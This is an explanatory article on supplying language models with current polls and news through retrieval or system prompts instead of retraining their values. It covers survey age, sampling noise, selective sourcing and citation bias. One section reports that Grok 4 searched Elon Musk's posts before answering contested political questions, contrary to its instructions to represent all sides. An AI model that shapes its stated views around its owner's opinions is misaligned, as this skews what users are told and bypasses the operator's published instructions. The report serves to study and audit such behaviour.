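# Retrieving Current Opinion Data Instead of Retraining a Language Model's Values

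## How a model's opinions are formed and why they age

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots built on these models about contested issues, such as whether abortion should be legal, how many immigrants a country should admit, and how much a government should spend on the climate. A model's answers depend on text and human feedback that its developer gathered before a certain date, but public opinion keeps changing after that date. Developers can retrain the model on newer material. Another proposal is to leave the model unchanged and give it recent polls, news reports and public statements when it answers.

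### From training text to a stance

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each continuation of a text is. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. That writing is full of opinions, so the model also learns which opinions tend to follow which questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes the result as a statistical prior over human opinions, meaning a starting estimate of how often people give each answer.

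*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely models follow that text. The researchers sampled documents from the training collections of three open models and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice applications, covering eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare, and compared the models' stances with those in the documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. In OLMo 3, the only model they could examine at successive stages of training, the stances already pointed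 the same way after pretraining alone. Eight issues is a small sample, though, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation cannot show whether different text would have produced different answers.

Post-training comes next and turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers to instructions. Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to teach the model to produce more of the better kind. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced models' stances through both steps. They asked small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics at intervals during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

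Fine-tuning set most of the models' stances, and it did so early. When one Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of the training steps. The same base model, fine-tuned instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, gained almost no neutrality (0.01) and moved toward supporting immigration (0.15). Neither dataset was compiled to teach a view on immigration. Preference training on a standard dataset changed little afterward, because the better and worse answers in each pair mostly took similar positions. It could change the models' stances when the researchers built pairs that differed clearly in values.

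The people who supply the feedback probably also influence a model's opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research poll questions with the US public's answers. Models tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than models with only pretraining did. One of the tuned models, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, although the public was divided.

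### Value-lock and democratic lag

Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed while it answers. They do not reflect a poll published this morning or any other event after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Even when opinion changes shortly before the cutoff, the writing that reflects the change is diluted by years of writing that does not.

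In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Gebru (2021) argued that social movements work partly by changing language, challenging the dominant account of events and replacing its terms and norms with new ones. As Black Lives Matter grew, for example, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and wrote and revised articles on earlier incidents. A model trained before such a shift keeps the older account, and every product built on the model repeats it. Bender and Gebru called this risk "value-lock", in which the technology "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". They doubted that even large companies could afford to fully retrain models often enough to keep pace. They thought fine-tuning might help if someone chose the new data carefully and could check that the model had learned the new framing.

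In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel (2025) raises a similar worry about courts. Judges often have to decide what a "reasonable person" would think, and they usually rely on intuition. Arbel proposed language models as a cheap check on that intuition, and replicated three studies of lay judgment with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He also warns of what he calls "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities instead of present ones. He asks whether a court in 2025 should judge negligence with a model trained before #MeToo or the pandemic. He suggests labeling each model with its cutoff date, keeping models away from subjects on which attitudes are shifting fast, and, for some uses, retraining or fine-tuning them regularly.

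The two arguments overlap, but addressing them takes different data. Arbel objects that the model has the wrong majority, which a good recent poll would correct. Bender and Gebru were concerned with perspectives that start out marginal, and a poll of the whole population will show those as a small minority for years. They added that movements with little press coverage may never enter the training text, and a search of recent news would miss them for the same reason. Fresh opinion data therefore addresses democratic lag more directly than value-lock.

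Polls age too. Arbel recounts that when the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was 25 years old.

In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tried to measure the lag using the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world many of the same questions since the 1980s. They asked four models to estimate how people in each of 40 countries would answer ten of its core items, without specifying a year. For the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, they then looked for the survey round that best matched each estimate. On average, that round was 4.5 years older than the country's latest survey for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Those latest surveys were already some years old at the time of the study.

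A model cannot match a survey newer than the latest one, so this measure can only show it as current or behind. A model that placed countries imprecisely would therefore appear to lag even if it had no pull toward the past. Averaged over countries, the latest survey round still fit best, as Liu and colleagues had also found for a smaller set of countries. But a larger test also suggests a lag. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,360 pairs of older and newer answers to the same survey questions across 72 countries. When six models were given no year, their estimates were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48 percent of cases.

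Asking a model for the present view does not solve this problem. When Daryani and colleagues named the year of the latest survey, the models' accuracy hardly changed. Saha and colleagues found that naming a year improved 20 to 44 percent of estimates and worsened a similar share. A date specifies the period the user means but adds no information about what people thought then.

Outdated opinions are only part of the mismatch between models and the public. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with human respondents to security surveys and reports that the gap hardly depended on the models' training cutoffs. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a later test of models on legal judgments of reasonableness, found them closer to men than to women, to white than to non-white respondents, to people over 45 than to younger people, and to those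 with a university degree than to those without. A newly trained model could still show the same pattern.

### Changing the weights or changing the context

A model does not store one fixed answer to a question. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and two expressions show where those probabilities come from:

P(answer | question; weights)

P(answer | question, retrieved data; weights)

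P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The context, which is all the text the model has available when it answers, goes between the bar and the semicolon. The weights, which training has already set, come after the semicolon. The first expression is the probability of an answer, given the question, for a model with these weights. The second adds recent opinion data to the context and doesn't change the weights.

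Suppose that 60 percent of adults in some country said in 2016 that it was acceptable for an employer to message staff about work in the evening, and that 35 percent say so now. Asked the same question, a model trained mostly on text from the earlier period might answer yes with a probability of 0.7. Retraining here means any change to the weights meant to change what the model says or does. If it works, the probability of a yes falls for every user, whether or not anyone mentions a poll. With retrieval, the developer keeps the old weights and adds the new poll to the prompt. The probability may fall just as far, but it returns to 0.7 when the poll is removed.

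The weights appear in both expressions, and the method depends on that. The model processes the poll with weights from the earlier period, and those weights determine how much the new figures change the answer, if at all.

Text reaches the context in several ways besides the user's typing. One is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a chatbot's operator places at the start of the context. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes the system prompts it uses in its own apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, begins with facts about the model and the company's products in case a user asks. An operator can also use the system prompt to report events that the training text missed, without changing the model's weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about the suspension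 of two Anthropic models in June 2026 under US export controls. The passage gives the dates, notes that they fall after the model's training cutoff, and instructs the model to confirm the events if asked and to look for newer information when it can search.

The other way is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents, the retrieval corpus, for items relevant to the question and adds them to the context. The corpus may be a fixed database of surveys or the open web. Retrieval can add different material for each question, whereas a system prompt stays the same until the operator edits it.

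A commercial chatbot's weights and context can both change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell why an answer has moved. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' scores for presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores of four of the chatbot configurations had drifted by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from other models on the same day. The paper lists several possible causes of the drift, including model updates, which may change the weights, and news found through web search, which changes only the context.

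### Three meanings of "tracking current values"

A developer who wants a model to keep up with what people value might want any of three things. The first is reporting, in which the model accurately describes what people now think. The second is answering as a given group would, as when researchers use a model to simulate survey respondents. The third is adoption, in which the model takes the prevailing view as its own standard and applies it in its advice and conduct.

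The question about evening messages shows how these differ. A model that reports would answer that 35 percent of adults now find such messages acceptable, down from 60 percent in 2016, and could stop there. A model answering as the country's adults would say yes about 35 times in 100, without citing a poll. If it were asked to answer as managers would, the share might be quite different. A model that has adopted the prevailing view would answer that the messages are not acceptable. It would also act on that view when nobody had raised the question. If asked at ten at night to write to a team about a deadline, it might suggest sending the message in the morning.

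A model can succeed in one sense and fail in the others. For example, it can report the 35 percent correctly and still advise managers as if it were 2016. In the research on aging, Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues asked models to estimate what a population thinks, so they measured a lag in reporting. Bhatia and colleagues recorded the stance a model takes in its own answers, which is closer to adoption. Whether a model should adopt majority views is a separate question, and a developer can want accurate reporting while rejecting adoption.

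The distinction between reporting opinions and adopting them also bears on an objection to the whole method. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of updating a model and classifies facts and specialist knowledge as things retrieval can update, but values and preferences as requiring further training. This is no obstacle to reporting opinions, because the share of a country that objects to evening messages is a fact that a model can look up. The objection has force for adopting them. Wu and colleagues had in mind a model that unlearns outdated notions and takes on new norms, and adding a poll to the context doesn't change the weights that hold the old ones.

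## The opinion data and who selects it

A model can look up what share of a country's people object to evening messages only if someone has polled a sample of them. Often nobody has done so recently, or at all, and a search returns news articles and social media posts instead. Polls, news reports and public statements measure different things, differ in how old they are when a model retrieves them, and leave out different groups of people. The developer or the company that runs the search engine may choose among these sources. The model may also choose, in effect, because it often writes the search queries and picks which results to use.

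### Polls, news reports and public statements

A poll records how a sample of people answered a fixed question. Of the three sources, only polls can give an opinion distribution, meaning the share of a population that chooses each answer. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of how well models simulate the values of different countries, relies on surveys for this reason. Records of how people express their values in speech and daily life cover too few countries, share no common measure and lack demographic details about each person.

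Large international surveys take years to complete. Many experiments with language models use the World Values Survey, whose seventh wave contains 97,220 interviews from 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Nearly all of the interviews took place between 2017 and 2022. The European Values Study, a partner organization, reports that the wave closed in April 2024 with a final update that included Indian data from 2023. As of December 2026, the answers are about three to nine years old.

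Wave 8 of the World Values Survey is under way, but its data do not appear to be public yet. It began in Canada and Thailand in January 2024 and was planned to continue through 2026 (World Values Survey, 2025). In Europe, interviews in the first country began in December 2025, with other countries following during 2026, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. The researchers who run the survey in each country can analyze the new data before the public release. As of May 2026, the World Values Survey news page listed no wave 8 data, and in July *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) still treated 2017–2022 as the most recent wave. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) used wave 7 for an experiment published in September.

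A developer who retrieves wave 7 today may therefore give a model older opinion data than it already has. For example, a recent model might estimate without retrieval that 45 percent of adults accept evening messages, when the true figure is now 35 percent. If the latest survey dates from 2018 and found 55 percent, retrieving it would move the model's report further from the truth.

It is unclear how often this happens. The lag Daryani and colleagues measured suggests that even wave 7 could be an improvement for some countries, although their method could not detect a model that was already more current than wave 7. A developer can at least compare the interview dates with the model's knowledge cutoff. The publication date is a poor substitute because some wave 7 answers were seven years old when the final version came out.

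Other surveys are more frequent. The International Social Survey Program runs a module every year, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* uses the 2020–2023 modules to check its main results. Ipsos' *What Worries the World* (2026) polls about 20,000 adults in 30 countries every month, but it covers pressing public issues, so it can't replace a long questionnaire on family, religion and morality.

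Even careful surveys leave people out. The European Values Study samples resident adults, so it misses teenagers and citizens living abroad. Surveys also miss whole countries, sometimes for lack of money. In January 2025, teams in Germany, Mexico, Chile and several other countries were still looking for funds for wave 8 of the World Values Survey. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favor the country they come from, and used Slovak respondents in place of Polish ones because wave 7 has no Polish respondents. A retrieval system that made the same substitution without disclosing it would report Slovak opinion as Polish.

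Some of the people interviewers approach never take part. The World Values Survey's rules, as IHSN reproduces them, describe this non-response as a growing concern. They also allow quota sampling in some countries, in which interviewers recruit a set number of each kind of respondent instead of drawing everyone at random.

News reports reflect what journalists and editors thought worth covering. They may describe a poll, but they also describe protests, court cases and arguments, none of which shows how many people hold a view. An article can reach a model within hours of publication and still rest on a poll from the previous year, so its date doesn't show how old the opinions in it are. News reports also leave out groups and movements that journalists ignore, as Bender and Gebru warned.

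Public statements, such as speeches, press releases and social media posts, can reach a model within minutes. They are good evidence of the views a person or organization wants to be known for, and of the reasons they give. They can also show a new framing of an issue before any pollster asks about it. But speakers select themselves, so counting their statements does not show what share of the public agrees. A thousand posts against work messages in the evening might come from a few hundred angry employees in a country where most people don't mind them.

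### When a change between polls is noise

Frequent polls reduce the problem of age, but two polls can differ even when opinion has not changed. Suppose that support for a policy is 50 percent in one poll of 1,000 people and 54 percent in the next. If both are simple random samples, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance alone typically moves it, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

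Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each poll. With these figures:

SE = √[(0.50 × 0.50)/1,000 + (0.54 × 0.46)/1,000] ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points

Dividing the change by its standard error gives z = 4/2.2, or about 1.8. By convention, a change is significant at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only one time in 20, so the four-point rise is not significant. With 3,000 people in each poll, the standard error would drop to 1.3 points and z would rise to about 3.1. Chance alone would produce a value that extreme about one time in 500.

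The best estimate from the smaller polls is still a four-point rise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 8.4, so they do not show that opinion stood still. If support had risen by four points, two polls of 1,000 people would fail to show a significant change more than half the time.

A system that revised its answer after every poll would often report noise. If true support stayed at 50 percent, consecutive polls of 1,000 people would differ by two points or more over a third of the time. Testing each change for significance reduces these false alarms, but a system that tested at the 5 percent level on monthly polls of 100 questions would still get about five a month, even if opinion stayed the same on every question.

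A safer approach is to retrieve every new poll but change the reported figure only when several polls together support a change. Three polls of 1,000 people that use the same question contain about as much information as one poll of 3,000. The drawback is that the figure won't reflect a real shift until more polls have come in. Detecting small shifts also requires very large samples. For a two-point change near 50 percent to be statistically significant, each side of the comparison needs about 4,800 people. On a question where opinion moves by a point or two a year, updating the figure once a year would lose little accuracy.

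National samples in values surveys are much smaller than that. European Values Study's *Surveys* gives a sample size of 1,200 per country for 2017. At that size, a result near 50 percent must change by about four points between rounds for the change to be statistically significant. Estimates for subgroups are less precise. If one respondent in ten were a manager, a country's sample would include about 120 managers, and an estimate of their views near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points.

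These calculations cover only random sampling error. Question wording, non-response and fake respondents can push every poll in the same direction, and larger samples do not fix that.

### Choosing among genuine polls

Selective sourcing means choosing genuine sources in a way that skews the account of what people think. Suppose ten polls from the same month put support for a policy at 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 50, 51, 53, 54 and 56 percent. The mean is 50. Someone could report average support of 54.3 percent, a clear majority, by citing only the three highest polls, or 45.7 percent, a clear minority, by citing only the three lowest. A fact-checker who looked up each cited poll would find no mistake in either report.

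A significance test does not detect this selection, because it assumes that nobody picked the polls for their results. It can even make the selected figure look stronger. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the top three together would have 3,000, and their average would have a standard error of only 0.9 points. Anyone who took these to be all the polls would confidently conclude that most people support the policy. Presenting the bottom three as last year's opinion and the top three as this year's would create an apparent rise of 8.7 points, with a z of about 6.7.

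The polls in this example also vary more than chance would explain. Their standard deviation is 3.7 points, compared with about 1.6 typically expected for samples of 1,000. Real polls can differ this much because they use different wording or reach different people, so someone could plausibly justify choosing almost any of them. One person might prefer the top three because their question is clearer, while another might prefer the bottom three because they cover older people better.

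If a search engine ranks pages partly by popularity, and surprising polls get more coverage, a model that uses the first three results will have a sample skewed toward surprising polls, even if nobody intends it.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, the chatbot Grok turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered political questions. Grok is made by Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X, and it can search both X and the web.

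On July 7, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new version instructed the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views that it could substantiate. A version from two months earlier had warned only against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. Some users complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right. One reported an answer that cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and described electing more Democrats as detrimental.

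Two days later, xAI released the model Grok 4. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The technology site TechCrunch found the same behavior on several other controversial topics.

Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict. The model's visible reasoning began with a statement that it had no personal opinions. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

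Grok's behavior was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". The behavior also changed with the wording. When Willison asked who "one" should support, Grok ran three web searches and two searches of X, then exceeded the one-word limit with a table of arguments on both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not search for Musk's opinion when asked a harmless question about the best type of mango.

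The system prompt did not explain the searches. Willison got Grok to repeat the prompt and found no mention of Musk there or in the separate instructions for the search tool. For controversial questions, the prompt called for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders", followed by the sentence about media bias. Searching Musk's posts did not follow the instruction to represent all parties.

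Observers disagreed about the cause. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, so it looked up Musk's views when asked for its own. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press story, reports two other views. The computer scientist Talia Ringer thought Grok was probably interpreting "you" to mean xAI's leadership. The software architect Tim Kellogg thought the behavior was "baked into the core of Grok" and did not come from a change to the system prompt. TechCrunch, quoted by Gizmodo, suggested that xAI may have designed Grok 4 to consider its founder's politics.

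xAI responded in steps. By July 13 it had added a note to the system prompt stating that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted, and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. On July 15 it gave an explanation close to Willison's. Asked what it thought, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI, and searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second change, which Willison (2025) also recorded, instructed Grok not to trust or search for outside sources when a question concerned its own identity or preferences.

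The difference between "you" and "one" supports xAI's explanation, but it does not show how the model acquired the tendency, and xAI had not published a system card, the technical document in which a developer usually describes a new model and its testing. The July 15 fix changed only the context and left the weights that had produced the searches unchanged, at least until xAI completed the promised fix to the model.

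Earlier, in February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In that case a person deliberately excluded sources based on their content, whereas in July, judging by the published instructions and xAI's account, the model itself inferred whose opinion to look for.

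The July instruction about media bias was deliberate too, but it discounted a class of sources without naming anyone to consult instead. It may have shifted Grok away from news reports and toward posts on X, but it can't by itself explain why Grok chose Musk's posts over everyone else's.

These two kinds of selection call for different checks, because a reader could find the February instruction in the system prompt, but the July behavior appeared only in the record of searches. The July case also shows a limit of using retrieval to correct for outdated values. If the model writes the queries, its weights influence which current opinions it finds as well as how it uses them.

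### Which outlets AI search tools cite

Grok 4's searches were unusual, but ordinary AI search also favors some sources over others. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations from real user conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. About 9 percent of the citations led to news outlets. The table below gives shares of those news citations.

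| Provider | Most-cited news site | Share of top 20 sites | Left-leaning sites | Right-leaning sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reuters.com (22.8%) | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | bbc.com (3.2%) | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist, including Reuters and the Associated Press. Yang describes the overall pattern as a pronounced liberal bias. The figures are lopsided, but Yang scored each site by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter, so the scores describe American audiences and not the content of articles. *Le Monde* and *Al Jazeera* count as left-leaning by this measure. The study also can't separate a model's selection of sources from that of the search engine that supplied its results.

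Business arrangements influence source choice too. For *Revealed* (2026), the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58 percent of its answers, the *Telegraph* in 4 percent and the *Daily Mail* in none. The BBC, Britain's most popular news source, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers, but Google's AI Overviews cited it for 52.5 percent of the queries that produced an overview, and Perplexity for 36 percent. IPPR attributes part of this to licensing and blocking. The *Guardian* has an agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies from using its content. OpenAI replied, in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and respects publishers' decisions to opt out.

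The exact percentages are uncertain with only 100 queries, but the gap between 58 percent and zero is far too large to be noise. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, on average, each tool gave 34 percent of its journalistic citations to a single news brand.

Some concentration is normal, since people also favor a few outlets, so Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with web traffic. He measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all outlets' squared market shares, which rises when a few outlets dominate. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems in the main dataset, from 1.23 times as concentrated for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. Carragher acknowledges that tools that cite only a few sources per answer may produce some of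 this effect automatically.

The language of the question also affected which outlets were cited. Carragher looked at citations to a country's own outlets in answers to people in that country. When users wrote in the national language, 16.7 percent of those citations went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0 percent when they wrote in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the gap, and a separate test that treated each country as one observation found no reliable effect among ten countries. For those two countries, the gap complicates collecting opinion data, because a developer would naturally search in Russian to find out what Russians think and would then get more material from outlets that the Russian state controls.

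*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) concludes that AI search tools draw on a broader set of sources than ordinary Google results do. Fewer than half of the links in Google's AI Overviews also appeared among the top ten ordinary results, and most of the AI tools cited less popular sites. This is compatible with the earlier finding that AI tools concentrate on a few news outlets, because a tool can cite sites beyond Google's first page and still cite the same few outlets across thousands of answers.

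Using several tools helps only partly. Carragher found a typical correlation of 0.65 between the systems' rankings of outlets, compared with the 0.26 that their shared link to traffic would predict. But *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites a comparison of 11,500 queries in which the sources used by Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini had an average similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical sets. Two tools may therefore cite different articles and still rank the same outlets highly.

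Yang, IPPR and Carragher studied general or news queries and did not isolate questions about public opinion. A tool asked for a poll result might retrieve it directly from the pollster, but when it relies on news coverage, it is likely to show the same patterns.

### Safeguards on source choice

Developers could publish the sources and instructions that a system uses. IPPR proposes standardized "nutrition labels" to show where AI news answers come from, and users were able to spot the February instruction because xAI had made Grok's system prompts public. But a list of approved sources does not determine which ones a model will use. All ten polls in the earlier example could be on the list while the model cites only the top three. Grok was searching for Musk's posts while its published instructions called for sources from all sides. Lists can also go out of date quickly because the way AI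 tools choose sources can change overnight (IPPR, 2026).

Readers may not make much use of such lists either. Yang analyzed 1,534 cases in which users chose between two AI answers that both cited news. Their choices were not significantly associated with either the political leaning or the quality of the cited outlets.

A fixed weighting rule gives a model less room to choose. For example, a developer could decide in advance to include every poll that meets certain standards and to weight each by its sample size. But whoever writes the rule may be able to guess which side it will help. xAI's instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased was itself a general rule. Still, requiring the rule to include every qualifying poll limits how far anyone can tilt the result. Giving double weight to the three highest of the ten polls would raise the average from 50 to 51 percent, while dropping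 the other seven would raise it to 54.3 percent.

Averaging polls removes much of the sampling noise and makes it harder to single out a convenient result. With ten polls of 1,000 people each, the standard error of the average is 0.5 points. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the polls share. If all ten miss the same group and overstate support by three points, the average will also be three points too high. Averages also react slowly. If support jumps by four points, a ten-poll average will have risen by only 1.2 points after three new polls. Many questions about values have no set of recent polls to average, and a developer may have only one survey, from 2018.

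Visible search logs show what the model itself chose to search for, and without them the Grok 4 case might have gone unnoticed, but they are incomplete evidence. *Scoring With the Engine* refers to an analysis of roughly 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the pages AI tools visited and those they cited, so the citations under an answer can't replace a full log. Even a full log omits relevant polls that the model never looked for and doesn't show why it chose one query over another. Willison, Ringer and Kellogg discussed the same visible searches but disagreed about the cause.

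A log also covers only one run. When asked the same question in two conversations, Grok consulted Musk's posts in one and its own past statements in the other. An auditor would need to repeat each question many times, in several wordings and languages, and compare the sources retrieved with a full list of the available polls.

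## How opinion data is retrieved and placed in the prompt

A developer can retrieve opinion data for each question or put a fixed summary of it in the system prompt. Most experiments have used retrieval and measured how closely the answers match survey results.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer divides the collection into items, such as single survey questions with their results, and passes each item through an embedding model. This small language model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index.

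When a user asks a question, the same embedding model converts it into a vector too. The software then scores every item by its cosine similarity to the question:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The score is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and a question about messaging staff at night had the vector (0.9, 0.4). A poll on evening work messages with the vector (0.8, 0.5) would score 0.99, and a poll on church attendance with the vector (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.50.

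Many systems then pass the best candidates to a reranker, a model that processes the question and one candidate together and scores the candidate's relevance. This catches connections that separately computed vectors can miss, but the reranker has to run once for every candidate, so developers usually apply it only to the top hundred or so.

The software pastes the remaining items into the prompt, along with instructions for using them. For example, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests prompts that instruct a model to answer a survey as a specific person, using that person's earlier answers as evidence. The software selects those answers by either shared words or similar meaning.

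*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert et al., 2026) compared 84 versions of this procedure for filling in answers that survey respondents had left blank. The versions differed in how they chose other respondents as examples, whether they used 10 or 100, and how the model replied. For the stronger of the two models tested, the format of the prompt and reply mattered most. That model did best when it gave a probability for each answer option and the software drew an answer from those probabilities.

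This procedure does not favor recent data. Polls from 2016 and 2026 with the same question have almost the same vector, so the older one may well rank first. A developer who wants current opinion has to filter the items by date, or at least include the interview dates in the prompt.

### A fixed digest in the system prompt

The operator can avoid the search by writing a digest. For example, the operator might write that 35 percent of adults in a country now accept evening work messages, and include the sample size and interview dates.

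With a digest, one organization decides which polls to include and how to word the findings. Its selection can be as skewed as a biased search, but it is made in one place. If the operator publishes the system prompt, anyone can compare the digest with the polls. To check retrieved material, an outsider would need the log for each answer. A digest is also easier to correct, because a single edit changes the text for all users. However, someone has to edit the digest to add a new poll, whereas a search can find the poll as soon as it enters the index.

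The main limit on placing opinion data in the prompt is its size. Wave 7 of the World Values Survey has about 259 questions on values, which makes roughly 17,000 opinion distributions for its 66 countries and territories. At 50 words each, they would fill about 850,000 words, and the model would have to process all of them to answer any question. A digest for one country would need about 13,000 words, which is feasible but still wasteful if most users want help with unrelated tasks, such as spreadsheets.

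Fixed text works better for narrow tasks. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) describes a system that simulates local opinion on proposed data centers. It puts state data, a county profile and project details in the system prompt, since all 13 survey questions concern the same project. The system prompt can also include material that changes with the question. A template in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) includes examples of how similar respondents answered the question being asked.

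An experiment in *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) suggests that using the same digest for every question loses the benefit of choosing examples relevant to each one. Choenni and Shutova put five survey questions into the prompt, each with the majority answer from the country whose values they wanted the model to match. Llama 3 8B's initial answers to 117 of 237 test questions did not always match the American majority. Choosing the five examples by how much their wording overlapped with the test question improved the answers to 73 percent of the 117. Randomly chosen examples from the same country did worse. A long digest might contain the relevant item anyway, but a short one often would not.

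### ValuesRAG: finding similar people

Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, built an index with an entry for each of the roughly 97,000 respondents in wave 7. A language model summarized each person's answers to 207 values questions, first by topic and then in a single paragraph. It also wrote a paragraph on the person's demographics, such as country, age, education and religion.

To predict how a new person would answer a question, the software compares demographic paragraphs by cosine similarity and finds the 100 most similar respondents. A reranker then narrows these to three. The prompt contains the three respondents' demographics and values, the new person's demographics, the question, and instructions for the model to identify the closest match among the three and infer the answer from that person's values.

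In one example, the new person was a 63-year-old American Presbyterian, and the question was whether premarital sex is wrong. The system retrieved summaries of two Protestant men, a 60-year-old with progressive politics and a 63-year-old with moderate views. Neither summary mentioned premarital sex, so the model still had to guess each man's view of it from his general outlook.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on six regional surveys. They reduced every answer to agree or disagree and counted how often the prediction matched the person's real answer. The table gives the percentage of matches for GPT-4o mini.

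| Region | No help | Demographic role | ValuesRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| United States | 60.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| China | 40.2 | 48.1 | 53.9 |
| India | 61.1 | 61.6 | 70.0 |
| Latin America | 42.0 | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| Africa | 39.2 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| Average | 49.7 | 57.6 | 62.0 |

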